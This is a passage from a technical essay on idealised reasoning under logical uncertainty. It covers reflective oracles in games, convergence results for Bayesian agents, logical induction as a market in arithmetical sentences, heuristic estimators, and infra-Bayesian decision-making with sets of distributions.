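The player asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, and plays heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. The player doesn't have to simulate all of its opponent's reasoning, because the opponent also just asks the oracle one question.

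Let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. The first player expects y from heads and 1 − y from tails, so its program outputs 1 with probability y. Likewise, the second player's program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

If y is above 1/2, the first player always plays heads, so the second always plays tails and y is 0. If y is below 1/2, the first player always plays tails, so the second always plays heads and y is 1. Both cases are contradictory, so y is 1/2. The same reasoning shows that x is 1/2. Both players choose at random, as in the game's only Nash equilibrium, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

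Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle follows its rule on their queries. A game with several equilibria has a different reflective oracle for each. For example, when two drivers must each choose a side of the road, one oracle has both drive on the left and another has both drive on the right, but the drivers may crash if they use different oracles. A shared oracle therefore helps the players coordinate, in addition to giving them computing power.

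### A class that contains its own Bayesians

Leike and colleagues use a reflective oracle to solve the grain of truth problem. Their hypotheses are all the environments that can be generated by a program that tosses coins and queries one particular reflective oracle. Some of these programs may never produce an output, which is the same problem that lets the Solomonoff prior's probabilities add up to less than 1. The oracle fixes this by assigning the missing probability to the possible outputs.

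This makes the class closed under Bayesian reasoning. A program with access to the oracle can list all the hypotheses, mix them and predict with the result, so the mixture is also in the class. For any environment in the class, such a program can also choose an optimal action by querying the oracle about which of two actions has the higher expected reward. If they tie, the oracle's answer may be random, but either action is optimal. An environment in the class can therefore include other Bayesian agents with priors over the same class.

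Putnam's construction no longer produces a counterexample. Suppose the sealed computer queries the oracle to find which symbol the reasoner considers more likely, then shows the other one. The computer is now one of the reasoner's hypotheses, so the reasoner's predictions must converge to the computer's true probabilities. Whenever the reasoner favours one symbol, the computer shows the other, and the predicted probability is wrong by more than 1/2. The reasoner can make only finitely many errors that large, so it must eventually give each symbol a probability of exactly 1/2. The oracle then gives each answer with equal probability, and the prediction is correct.

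Leike and colleagues also prove that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. An algorithm builds a table of approximate answers, adding one query at each stage. It runs the programs in the table for a limited number of steps, checks whether the answers break the rule, and revises earlier answers if it can't extend the table. Each stage has only finitely many possible tables, so the algorithm eventually changes any given entry only to make it more accurate.

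### Convergence in known and unknown games

In 2016, Leike and colleagues said that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem immediately implies convergence for Bayesian players who know the game. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, point out that it did not prove this or construct the necessary class of strategies, and they provide both the proof and the construction.

Their theorem assumes that the game is computable and repeats the same round forever, that each player knows its own payoffs and sees everyone's moves, and that a player's beliefs about different opponents are independent. Each player's prior must also cover every strategy that a program with access to the shared oracle can carry out. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the players eventually behave almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium.

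If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth does not guarantee that they will learn to play well. Leike and colleagues give an example with matching pennies. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads, so the first player wins two-thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But each player's prior assigns very high probability to never receiving another reward if it departs from its current strategy. Neither departs, so neither learns that this belief is false. Both players predict what actually happens well, but they are badly wrong about what would happen if they acted differently.

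The main convergence theorem therefore uses agents that explore by Thompson sampling. Such an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. For any ε > 0, the probability that each such player's strategy is within ε of the best response tends to 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, contains the proofs of the multi-agent results.

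This theorem covers any computable game with finitely many possible actions and observations and bounded rewards, whether or not the game repeats. Players don't need to know at first that they have opponents. The strategies are limit-computable, but they all use the same oracle. The theorem also doesn't guarantee good responses in situations that never arise, because the players cannot learn about them.

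The results don't contradict Nachbar's theorem, because this class of strategies violates his condition about deterministic strategies. Some randomised strategies in the class use the oracle in ways that no deterministic strategy in the class can imitate.

Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply either, because the class is countable and doesn't allow arbitrary real changes to the payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle can adjust the exact probabilities in a Bayesian mixture through how it handles programs that don't halt, which can create the ties that randomisation requires. This resolves the apparent conflict, but payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution would still fall outside the class with probability 1.

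### An agent that predicts its own actions

An agent can also be uncertain about itself. Wyeth and colleagues consider Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that models its own future behaviour as well as its environment. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that its later actions will follow its self-model, so it does not plan them all in advance.

Earlier work on Self-AIXI assumed that the agent's hypotheses about itself included its actual strategy, but did not construct a set of hypotheses that met this assumption. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the strategies available with a reflective oracle form such a set. The existing convergence argument also needs a condition about situations that the agent's strategy would not lead to, and nobody has shown that any combination of strategies and environments satisfies it, so their result doesn't show that the agent will learn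 to act optimally.

Two other papers from 2025 study agents that predict their own actions. Wyeth and Hutter's *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* concentrates on a version of AIXI that treats its actions and observations as a single sequence drawn from a Solomonoff-style prior. It proves formal versions of several failures that critics had described informally. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, develops a theory of Bayesian agents that are uncertain about their own actions as well as their observations. In this theory, an agent's predictions about itself inform its predictions about others that run similar algorithms, which allows forms of cooperation that ordinary game theory does not.

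### Logical omniscience remains

None of these constructions provides a reasonable probability for an unproved theorem. An assignment that satisfies the reflection principle is coherent with PA, so it already gives probability 1 to the correct value of every digit of π. A reflective oracle leaves no uncertainty about these digits either. Suppose a program calculates the 10¹⁰⁰th digit and outputs 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even. When asked whether the program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, the oracle must, by definition, immediately answer correctly.

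The oracle can also distinguish theorems from refutable sentences. Given a sentence A, we can write a program that searches for a proof of A and a proof of not-A, and outputs 1 if it finds the first and 0 if it finds the second. When we ask whether the program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, the oracle must answer "yes" if A is a theorem and "no" if A is refutable. No ordinary program can do this, so when we use the oracle to remove the second obstacle, we assume away the first.

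Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge that real agents have limited computing power, but regard the perfect Bayesian reasoner as a useful first approximation. Leike and colleagues hope that the limit-computable version will lead to practical methods. However, the convergence theorems apply to the completed oracle and guarantee nothing about the answers a program gives while still revising its table.

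The assumption of a shared oracle is also hard to justify, as Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge, although they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Even if players agree on the final oracle, those who approximate it may stop at different stages and get different answers to the same query. Nothing then ensures that their beliefs about each other are consistent.

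## How does logical induction answer the two obstacles?

A reasoner with limited computing power needs sensible probabilities before any proof appears, and it has no oracle to consult. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues adapted the Dutch book argument into a test for such a reasoner. The classical argument allows a bookie with perfect logical knowledge, but the new test uses bookies with limited computing time, and the reasoner fails only if one of them can win an unlimited amount. A reasoner that passes is called a logical inductor.

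### A market in sentences

Logical induction treats the reasoner as running a market in arithmetical sentences. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every sentence and must buy or sell at that price. The price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence on that day, so 40 cents means a probability of 0.4.

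Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds theorems of PA to a growing list. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. The order doesn't matter as long as a program produces the list and every theorem eventually follows from it.

A trader is a strategy that places orders each day, and the orders can depend on all the prices so far. A program must write out the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, meaning at most some fixed power of n. The time limit therefore grows each day, but it may be far shorter than the time the reasoner takes to set the prices.

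Most sentences are unsettled on any given day, so the value of a trader's holdings is uncertain. Garrabrant and colleagues value them in every plausible world, meaning every assignment of true or false to sentences that obeys truth tables and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if, across plausible worlds, its losses never exceed some fixed sum but its gains have no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no trader of this kind exploits the market.

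Valuing shares in plausible worlds lets a trader profit from sentences that PA can neither prove nor disprove. Suppose the market sells one such sentence, "PA is consistent", at 20 cents and its negation at 30 cents. A trader that buys ten shares of each pays $5 and holds shares worth $10 in every plausible world. If the market kept offering these prices, the trader would exploit it.

### Sixty cents a share

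Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 40 cents every day, and the theorem prover publishes the sentence on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day never risks more than $4. From day 10 on, each share it buys is certainly worth $1, so it gains 60 cents a day forever. The price therefore can't stay at 40 cents.

The same reasoning applies to theorems that the prover takes a very long time to reach. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but PA cannot prove this general claim. PA can still prove it for each particular input, by tracing the program's steps. Let the nth sentence be "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Writing this sentence takes almost no time, but the proof may not appear until long after day n.

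If the market often prices the nth sentence at 40 cents on day n, a trader can buy one share, wait for the proof, collect the dollar, and then buy another share at the next opportunity. It gains 60 cents each time and never has more than 40 cents at risk. A trader that buys at any price below 99 cents gains at least a cent each time, so the price can be below 99 cents on only finitely many of the days when the trader is ready to buy. With a refinement to handle the days the trader spends waiting, this argument shows that the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to $1.

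So from some day on, the market gives each new case of the pattern a high probability before it is proved. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. The result holds for any sequence of theorems that a program can write out in polynomial time, however long their proofs are. The trader can wait because the definition of exploitation does not penalise delay, which is also a weakness, as we will see.

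### How a program can set the prices

It is not obvious that any program can meet the criterion, because the prices depend on what the traders will do, and the traders respond to the prices. Consider the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". A trader should buy if the price is below 50 cents, since the sentence is then true, and sell otherwise, since it is then false. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at every price.

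Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then order nothing at some price in between, and the market can set its price there.

The algorithm first deals with a single trader. Given a list of prices for the sentences the trader might trade today, it adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, then replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only sentences that cost a full dollar and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit in any world.

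For example, if the trader orders 0.8 − p shares of a sentence at price p, the adjustment gives p + (0.8 − p) = 0.8, so the fixed price is 80 cents and the trader orders nothing. A trader that orders one share at any price pushes the price up to $1 and gains nothing. A program may not find the exact fixed point, but it can search lists of fractional prices until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. Over all days, the trader gains less than $1.

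Next, the algorithm combines all the traders into one. It can list them by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and having a program place no orders if it runs out of time. Some of these traders would run up unlimited losses, so the algorithm gives each one a budget of b dollars and scales down any orders that could take its losses beyond b dollars in some plausible world. It makes a version of the kth trader for each whole-dollar budget b, gives this version a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, and adds up the weighted orders. The kth trader joins on day k, so only finitely many traders are active on any day. The combined trader can never lose more than $2, the sum of each budget times its weight.

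The market posts prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing. Suppose some trader on the list could still exploit them. Its losses have a limit, so a version with a large enough budget trades exactly as the original does. The combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of that version's unlimited gains and could lose at most $2 on everything else, so its own gains would be unlimited too. But the algorithm sets the prices to keep the combined trader's gains below $1, so no trader on the list exploits the market.

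The market price combines the traders' different opinions. Suppose that at price p, a trader with weight 3/4 orders 0.9 − p shares and another with weight 1/4 orders 0.5 − p. Their combined weighted order is 0.8 − p, which is zero at 80 cents, so that is the price. A trader that keeps losing uses up its budget and then has less influence on the price.

### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from the criterion, mostly by describing a trader that would exploit any market lacking the property. For example, the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could repeatedly buy a share below 40 and sell it above 60, gaining more than 20 cents each time at little risk.

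The limit prices are coherent with PA. Suppose PA proves that A and B are incompatible, but the limit price of "A or B" is less than the sum of the limit prices of A and B. Once the prover has published the incompatibility, a trader can buy "A or B" and sell A and B separately. The payoffs cancel out in every plausible world, so the trader keeps the difference in price and can repeat the trade every day.

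Similar trades make prices fit the logical relations between sentences long before anyone can prove or disprove the sentences themselves. If a fast program can write out groups of seven sentences, and PA proves that exactly three in each group are true, the prices in the nth group add up to about 3 on day n, even if nobody can tell which three are true.

A logical inductor also learns frequencies. Let the nth sentence be "the digit of π at position Ack(n, n) is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so quickly that nobody could calculate more than the first few of these digits. Suppose that about a tenth of the sentences are true, and that no rule a trader could use picks out a part of the series with a different proportion. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 10 cents. The assumption about the digits is unproved, as in the Benford test. But the same algorithm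 both learns frequencies and respects logical relations, a combination that MIRI had reported was hard to achieve.

Calibration is more complicated, because good prices can look badly calibrated. Suppose the sentences in a series come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each cluster has its own unpredictable digit, and its sentences are all true if the digit is even and all false if it is odd. The right price for every sentence is 50 cents. But if the fourth cluster is true, at least 1,000 of the first 1,111 sentences (90%) are true. A logical inductor therefore has a weaker guarantee. For a series of decidable sentences, the difference between its average price and the proportion of truths comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, and if the difference converges, it converges to zero. The difference always converges to zero if a trader has time to find out whether each sentence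 is true before the market prices the next one.

A logical inductor is a program, so sentences of arithmetic can describe its prices, and the inductor learns to predict them. If the price of the nth sentence in a quick series is clearly between 60 and 70 cents on day n, the price of the statement that it is in this range tends to $1. Paradoxical sentences do no damage. The price of "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 80 cents" converges to 80 cents. The prices come so close to 80 cents that traders can't tell whether they are above or below it, so to any trader the sentences look like coin tosses that come out true 80% of the time. A coherent assignment that satisfies the reflection principle treats such sentences in much the same way, but no program can compute it.

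A logical inductor also learns not to expect its prices to drift up or down. Its price for the nth sentence today approaches the price it expects that sentence to have on a given later day. If it expected a 30-cent share to cost 70 cents next month, a trader could profit by buying now and selling then.

Finally, the limit prices apply to empirical sequences. We can add to the language symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, about which PA proves nothing, and let them stand for successive bits of data. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for some constant C above 0, the limit prices give every finite stretch of data at least C times its probability under the Solomonoff prior. By the argument that bounds the loss of mixtures, the total log loss of the limit prices therefore never exceeds that of the Solomonoff prior by more than −log₂ C bits.

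The reverse is not true. The limit prices give positive probability to the event that the data record a completion of PA, with the nth bit showing whether the nth sentence is true. The Solomonoff prior gives this event probability 0, because no randomised program has a positive chance of producing a completion. So there are sequences on which the limit prices do better by an arbitrarily large factor.

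### Computable every day, coherent only in the limit

None of this contradicts the theorem that no computable assignment is coherent with PA. A program can compute the prices for any given day, but they become coherent only in the limit, and no program can compute the limiting prices.

The daily prices go wrong on versions of the sentence G from the sorting argument. For a market whose prices are exact fractions, we can build a version of G for each day n that is true exactly when its price on that day is below 50 cents. These sentences are also paradoxical, so the day-n price of day n's version converges to 50 cents as n grows. Each version is either true or false, so that price is wrong by about half a dollar. Anyone who works out the prices for day n can then settle that day's version, and its later prices go to $0 or $1, but the market misprices a new version each day. No trader can profit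 from these errors because none can tell in which direction they lie.

Daily prices can violate even the truth-table rules that Eisenstat's prior always satisfied. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a market that prices "A and B" at 12 cents and B alone at 1 cent on day 17. Dividing the first price by the second gives A a conditional probability of 1,200 percent given B, so they cap such ratios at 100 percent.

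The limits also can't give probability 1 to all true Π1 sentences, a drawback they share with every limit-computable prior that is coherent with PA. The limit price of any undecidable sentence is strictly between 0 and 1. If the price tended to 0, a trader with $1 could buy a share at under 50 cents, another at under 25 cents, another at under 12.5 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than its dollar, but its shares would be worth an unlimited amount in plausible worlds where the sentence is true. The definition counts this as exploitation, even though nobody would ever have to pay the trader. The limiting probability that PA is consistent is therefore less than 1.

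It does become confident of every finite version of that claim. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to $1. Similarly, if a program never stops but PA cannot prove it, the price of "the program stops" does not tend to $0 or $1, but the price on day n of "the program stops within f(n) steps" tends to $0. This seems to be enough confidence for most practical purposes.

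### No true hypothesis is needed

The failure of realizability matters less here because a trader can bet on only some sentences. A Bayesian hypothesis has to assign a probability to every sentence, and any computable hypothesis will be badly wrong about some theorems. A trader whose strategy uses only the fact that a certain program outputs 0, 1 or 2 can make money without betting on Goldbach's conjecture, and its profits are enough to correct the prices of the sentences it does bet on.

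This also defeats the troll. A trader would earn nearly a dollar from each swing it caused between 0.001 and 0.999, so a logical inductor's price for x must converge. The convergence theorem holds for any computable order of theorems. This includes the order produced by a troll that chooses each day's theorems after seeing the previous day's prices. The algorithm needs only the theorems published so far, so one program could run both the troll and the market, which makes the order computable.

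Putnam's construction still works, but it proves less. Let the nth bit of a sequence be whichever value has the lower market price on day n. A program can produce this sequence, and the market never predicts it better than a coin toss would. The prices for these bits approach 50 cents. No trader does better than a coin toss either, because producing the sequence requires the market's prices to a greater accuracy than any trader can use.

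The guarantee is therefore that the market is optimal among a class of rivals, not that it is reliable in every possible world. Sterkenburg objected that the Solomonoff predictor was not the same kind of method as its rivals. That objection has less force here because the market and the traders are all computable, although the market takes longer to run than any of the traders it has to withstand. Allowing the traders as much time as the market would bring back Putnam's problem.

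### The price of the guarantee

The convergence theorems don't usefully indicate how long convergence takes, and no better analysis could fully fix this. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence, a day after which the sentence's price stays within 1/4 of its limit. We could then use the price on that day to separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.

The algorithm puts a bound on each trader's gains. If the kth trader never loses as much as b dollars, the combined trader receives at least 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ of that trader's gains, may lose up to $2 on the others, and gains less than $1 overall. The kth trader must therefore gain less than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. For the hundredth trader, with a budget of $1, this argument rules out only gains of more than about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars, which allows a very large number of mistakes at 60 cents a share.

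The criterion also doesn't constrain the prices on any single day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices on finitely many days are replaced with any others. It could therefore price "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7" at 99 cents for longer than anyone could wait. Requiring only good limits would allow the same thing for every digit. The criterion does better because it constrains the price of the nth sentence on day n, though only across the whole series.

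The algorithm also takes a very long time to run. Each day, it searches through lists of prices and checks each list against every combination of truth values for the sentences involved. With 100 sentences, there can be more than 10³⁰ combinations. Using a smaller class of traders, such as those limited to n² steps, would reduce the work but also the number of patterns the market learns. Users also cannot direct the algorithm to concentrate on a question that matters for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

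David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, made a more basic criticism in the comments on Yuan's post. He thinks one of the most interesting questions is what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture, and that much of the answer is analogy. He quoted the mathematician John Morgan, who said that experts had no consensus on the Poincaré conjecture until William Thurston made it part of a broader conjecture. Evidence for the broader conjecture then convinced them of both, although that evidence had no direct bearing on the Poincaré conjecture.

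Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, replied that a logical inductor detects any analogy that a trader can use. If a fast program can write out two series of hard sentences, and the nth sentences of the two series are usually both true or both false, the market will use the prices in one series to set those in the other. Another commenter, Mike Shulman, doubted that many real analogies match sentences one for one like this. Benson-Tilsen agreed, but added that if mathematicians have some procedure for making good guesses, a polynomial-time program could presumably trade on those guesses, and the market would have to become at least as accurate.

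This may be true, but it does not determine what we should believe about a particular conjecture today. Garrabrant and colleagues began by asking how much Zhang's theorem should raise our confidence in the twin prime conjecture, and the logical induction criterion is compatible with almost any answer.

### Updating without conditioning

A Bayesian who learns a theorem uses a formula to update the probability of everything else, but a logical inductor has no such formula. When the prover publishes a theorem, some worlds stop being plausible, some traders' budgets change, and the algorithm computes new prices. Prices also change on days when no relevant theorem has been published, because more traders have joined. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that this mechanism is "not very transparent" and hope for a more principled account of it.

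We can still condition a logical inductor on a sentence. If we replace each day's prices in a logical inductor for PA with the prices conditional on that sentence, the result is a logical inductor for PA with the sentence as an extra axiom. The same is true if we condition on a growing list of sentences that a fast program can write out. However, the ordinary daily changes in the prices do not come from conditioning.

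Demski defended this kind of updating in *Radical Probabilism* (2020), an essay that develops an idea of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Jeffrey pointed out that people often change their minds without becoming certain of anything. Someone who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight may come away 70% sure that it is green, without being able to name any statement they have learned for certain. Jeffrey gave a rule for such cases. If the observer's probability for E changes to a new value, the new probability of A is

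P(A given E) × new P(E) + P(A given not-E) × new P(not-E).

Conditioning is the special case of this rule in which the new P(E) is 1. The rule still keeps the old conditional probabilities, but Demski argues that a reasoner who thinks for longer may have good reason to change those too.

Lewis's betting argument for conditioning seems to forbid this. But in the earlier example of a sure loss, the bookie had to place the first bets before the agent learned anything, which required knowing in advance how the agent's price would change. If neither the agent nor the bookie can foresee what further thought will do to the price, the bookie can't arrange a sure loss. According to Demski, the argument then shows only that beliefs should not drift in a foreseeable direction or swing back and forth forever. Logical inductors meet both requirements in the long run.

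This convincingly answers the charge that a reasoner who doesn't condition must be irrational. It does not show that a logical inductor's updates are good, because a reasoner could meet both requirements and still respond foolishly to a particular proof.

### Bets on sentences that no check can settle

In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) object that logical induction depends too much on one formal theory. A share pays out when PA proves the sentence, and nothing in the market explains why anyone should trust PA. They would like the explanation to be that formal theories make money for the traders who use them. They also object that the framework doesn't use the relation between "F(n)" and "there is an n such that F(n)".

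That complaint is only partly fair. The limit price of "there is an n such that F(n)" is never below that of F(n), because F(n) implies it. The limits do not satisfy the Gaifman condition, but no coherent assignment that satisfies it can be limit-computable.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's own proposal does not use a theorem prover, so it needs another way to settle bets on sentences like the twin prime conjecture, which no finite amount of checking can verify or refute. Checking whether a sentence holds among the numbers up to larger and larger limits doesn't work in general. For example, "There is a number at least as large as every number" is false, but it holds among the numbers up to any given limit. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable payment scheme can work for all sentences with up to four alternating quantifiers. If the payments always tended to $1 for true sentences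 and $0 for false ones, they would define truth for these sentences in a simpler form than Tarski's theorem allows.

They therefore turn each share into a game. When a sentence begins with "for all", the holder's opponent picks a finite set of numbers, and the holder exchanges the share for one in the claim that all those cases are true. When it begins with "there is", the holder picks the set and gets a share in the claim that at least one of those cases is true. This continues until a program can check the remaining claim, and the share pays $1 if that claim is true. With the twin prime conjecture, the opponent might pick 1,000, and the holder could then win by picking 1,019, because 1,019 and 1,021 are both prime.

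The price of a share is what traders will pay to play the holder's side. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that this isn't quite a probability of truth. For instance, PA proves that for every program there is a number m such that if the program ever stops, it stops within m steps. But to be sure of winning, the holder would need a way to find m for any program the opponent picked, which would solve the halting problem. A share in this theorem might therefore sell for less than a dollar. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh connect the price with constructivism, the view that to prove something exists, one must show how to find it.

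### Estimates from a given set of arguments

In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu introduced another line of work, on what a particular set of arguments supports. This is closer to the question about Zhang's theorem. They start from mathematicians' habit of treating two things as independent until somebody points out a connection.

Twin primes are a good example. A number near n is prime with probability about 1/ln n, so a first estimate of the chance that n and n + 2 are both prime is 1/(ln n)². Noticing that n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even doubles the estimate. Similar corrections for division by 3, 5, 7 and so on bring the factor down from 2 to about 1.32. The estimates add up to infinity over all n, which is a reason to expect infinitely many twin primes, though not a proof.

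Christiano, Neyman and Xu call a program that does this in general a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments, and outputs the best estimate in light of those arguments. A new argument may raise or lower the estimate, and a proof is an argument strong enough to settle it. Unlike a logical inductor's prices, the estimate depends on the arguments supplied, not on how many days the program has run.

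It is much less clear that a good heuristic estimator exists. The 2022 paper proposed properties that one should have and left open whether any efficient program has them all. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), the same researchers, with Jacob Hilton and Andrea Lincoln, argued that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, much as a logical inductor's current prices come to match its estimates of its future prices. They found difficulties with each of the several ways they tried to make this precise, so heuristic estimators still have no counterpart to the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues found for their criterion.

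## Can incomplete hypotheses replace the realizability assumption?

Logical inductors do not need a true hypothesis, largely because a trader can bet on a few sentences and ignore the rest. An incomplete hypothesis similarly describes only some features of the data, whereas an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the reasoner might observe. For example, "every even-numbered bit is 0" gives no probabilities for the odd-numbered bits.

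A Bayesian can't get the same effect by treating the bits that a hypothesis doesn't predict as coin tosses. Suppose the even-numbered bits are all 0 and the odd-numbered bits are the binary digits of π. Hypothesis A assigns probability 1 to each even bit being 0 and treats the odd bits as tosses of a fair coin. Hypothesis B predicts every odd bit correctly, but assigns only probability 0.9 to each even bit being 0. Each pair of bits then has probability 0.5 under A and 0.9 under B, so the odds shift towards B by a factor of 1.8 with each pair. A loses nearly all its weight because of its coin-toss predictions for the odd bits, even though its predictions for the even bits are correct. A mixture of the two therefore soon follows B almost completely, and keeps assigning a probability of about 0.1 to a 1 in the even positions, where no 1 has ever appeared.

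Adding a third hypothesis that combines the best parts of A and B would solve this case. But if the reasoner can't compute the process that generates the odd bits, it has no correct combination to add.

### Forecasting with sets of distributions

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) represents an incomplete hypothesis as a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences, meaning that the set contains every mixture of its members. For the hypothesis "every even-numbered bit is 0", the set contains every distribution that assigns probability 1 to 0s in the even positions, whatever it implies about the odd ones. A hypothesis is true if the real process is in its set, so several incomplete hypotheses can be true at once. For example, "every even-numbered bit is 0" is compatible with "every bit whose position ends in 7 is a 1".

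After each observation, the forecaster gives a probability distribution over the entire rest of the sequence. Kosoy proved that for any countable list of incomplete hypotheses, there is a single forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every true hypothesis on the list. In the example, the forecaster's probability that the next even bit will be 0 tends to 1, and so does its probability that the even bit 100 places later will be 0. The odd bits can come from any process, including an adversary who chooses them after seeing the forecasts.

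This is a weaker counterpart of Blackwell and Dubins's merging of opinions. Kosoy's theorem in effect covers only a limited stretch ahead, rather than questions about the whole infinite future. The forecaster may be almost certain about each of the next hundred even bits and still doubt that the pattern will last forever.

The proof adapts the market from logical induction, with gamblers in place of traders. Each incomplete hypothesis has its own gamblers, whose bets are favourable if the hypothesis is true. Such bets exist because each hypothesis is a convex set of distributions. If a forecast lies outside the set, some bet is fair according to the forecast but profitable on average under every distribution in the set.

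For example, suppose a sensor reports 0, 1 or 2, and 30% of the time it replaces the correct reading with a random one. Each report has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the sensor is measuring. If the forecaster gives a report of 0 a probability of only 0.05, a gambler can spend 5 cents on a ticket that pays $1 if the report is 0, and that ticket is worth at least 10 cents. As in logical induction, a fixed-point theorem provides forecasts at which the gamblers together can't make a net profit. So no gambler can win an unlimited amount, and the forecasts must therefore approach the set.

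Kosoy calls this setting "partially realizable". The true process must satisfy a hypothesis on the list but can otherwise be arbitrary. The paper leaves computing time aside, although it notes that a forecaster always needs more computing power than the hypotheses it uses.

### Choosing an action by its worst case

A set of distributions doesn't give an action a single expected value, so an agent needs another way to choose. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have been developing one, called infra-Bayesianism, since 2020. They introduced it online as Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. The agent values each plan by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, and chooses the plan with the highest value. Kosoy and Appel call whatever picks the worst distribution "Murphy".

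*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the rule with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Each urn has two tickets, one that pays $100 if a randomly drawn ball is red and one that pays $100 if it is black. People usually value the second urn's two tickets equally, but less than the first urn's tickets. A Bayesian can't do this, because the values of the two tickets on each urn must add up to $100.

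Suppose instead that the agent considers every probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6 for the second urn. The red and black tickets are then each worth $40 in the worst case. If the agent sells a red ticket, the worst case is a 0.6 probability of having to pay, so it won't sell for less than $60. It neither buys nor sells at prices between $40 and $60. The Dutch book argument assumes a single fair price for each ticket, which this agent doesn't have.

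The agent would still pay up to $100 for both tickets together, because one of them is certain to win. It would also pay up to $50 for a single ticket if it could choose the colour by tossing a fair coin, because its chance of winning would then be 50% whatever the urn contained. Under this rule, randomising can be strictly better than any fixed choice, which is never true for a Bayesian.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

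Conditioning each distribution in the set separately can make an agent regret a good plan. Diffractor and Vanessa give an example in which an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent is in one of two environments, COPY or REVERSE HEADS, and has no probabilities for which. In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 for either answer if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

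Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails helps in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS, so the agent only has to decide what to say if it sees heads. Its expected rewards before the toss are:

| Plan | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The best plan is to say "tails" every time. If the coin lands heads, which is equally likely in both environments, either answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both answers then have a worst case of 0, so an agent that looks only at what can still happen no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

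The solution is to keep a record of the reward the plan would have earned if the coin had landed tails. That reward contributed 0.5 to the expected reward in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The heads branch has probability 1/2, so saying "tails" now is worth 0.5 + 0 in COPY and 0.25 + 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. These totals match the first row of the table, and those for saying "heads" match the second, so the agent still prefers "tails".

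A Bayesian with a single distribution doesn't need to record the reward from branches that didn't occur, because it would add the same amount to the value of every action. With a set of distributions, the amount differs between them and can change which one is the worst. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis therefore contains pairs, each with the unscaled weight remaining on the possible futures and a constant for the reward from branches that didn't occur. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements planning with such pairs for finite problems.

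The plan stays consistent, but unlike in Bayesian updating, the agent's updated beliefs depend on its rewards and on what it would have done in a situation that never arose.

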